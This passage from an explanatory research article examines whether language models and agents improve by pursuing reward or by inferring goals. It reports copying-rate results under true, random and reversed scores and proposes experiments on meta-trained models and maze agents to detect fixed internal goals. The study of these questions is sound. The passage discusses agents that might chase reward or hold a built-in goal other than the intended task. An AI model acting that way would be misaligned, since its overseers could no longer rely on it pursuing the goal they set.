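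A second analysis used six models and kept the earlier attempts fixed, so that only the scores differed. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement, 133 improved without depending on true scores, and 14 improved most with true scores. The last figure probably understates the effect of reward, because ties were counted as improvement that didn't depend on true scores. If the true, random and swapped scores had been interchangeable and ties had been rare, true scores would have come first in about 49 of the 147 improved cases. They came first in only 14, so ties were probably common, as expected on problems where a model passes every test or none.

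Kwon and colleagues also measured how often the model reproduced one of its earlier programs. It reproduced the following shares of the best and worst attempts in its context:

| What the model saw | Worst attempt | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, but with this attempt's score reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

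True scores shifted copying towards the better program, as reinforcement learning would, and reversing the score undid the shift. Kwon and colleagues measure the model's probability of writing the program again and call the effect of scores small, about 14% of the effect of seeing an attempt. But in the table of copying rates, true scores added 1.2 percentage points for the best attempt, while seeing it without a score added only 0.7. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context had a larger effect than either, raising its copying rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

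These models were not meta-trained agents, and the researchers leave open whether specially trained models would respond more to reward. They also tested no model above 100 billion parameters. The result still undermines the common inference that if a system improves with experience, it must be pursuing reward, because a frozen system can improve this way on a new problem while mostly disregarding the reward.

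### Experiments that would separate learning from goals

To test whether meta-training makes a language model follow the reward, researchers could run the same four score conditions on a model before and after ORBIT's training on games. In Mastermind, they would have to keep the feedback on each guess correct and alter only the message about success. If the trained model kept solving the puzzle despite a reversed message, it would be pursuing the goal described in the prompt, whereas if it began to avoid correct solutions, it would be following the reward.

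Experimenters could train an agent without language on many mazes in which the reward is always on a green object, then put the reward on a blue object and let the agent see the reward it gets there. Varying the layouts at the same time would separately measure how broadly it learns. If the agent keeps visiting green objects, it might have a fixed goal, or it might be inferring tasks with a prior that the reward is always on a green object. Its behaviour alone can't show which. But Gibson and colleagues switched a network's predictions by inserting the task representation from another sequence, and a similar intervention might work here. If inserting a representation of "blue" made the agent take sensible routes to blue objects in unfamiliar mazes, its navigation would be using a replaceable target. If the agent couldn't be redirected this way, the green target might be built into the policy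 itself.

To test for search, an experimenter could change the value of an outcome just before the agent acts, as in the bandit where the known arm rises from 0.55 to 0.60, using values absent from training. The experimenter could also give the agent extra computation steps before it chooses. A network that compares plans should adjust its first action and do better with the extra steps, while one that relies on stored responses should gain little from them. Combining these tests with a conflict between the observed reward and the training target would show separately whether the agent plans and what it plans for.
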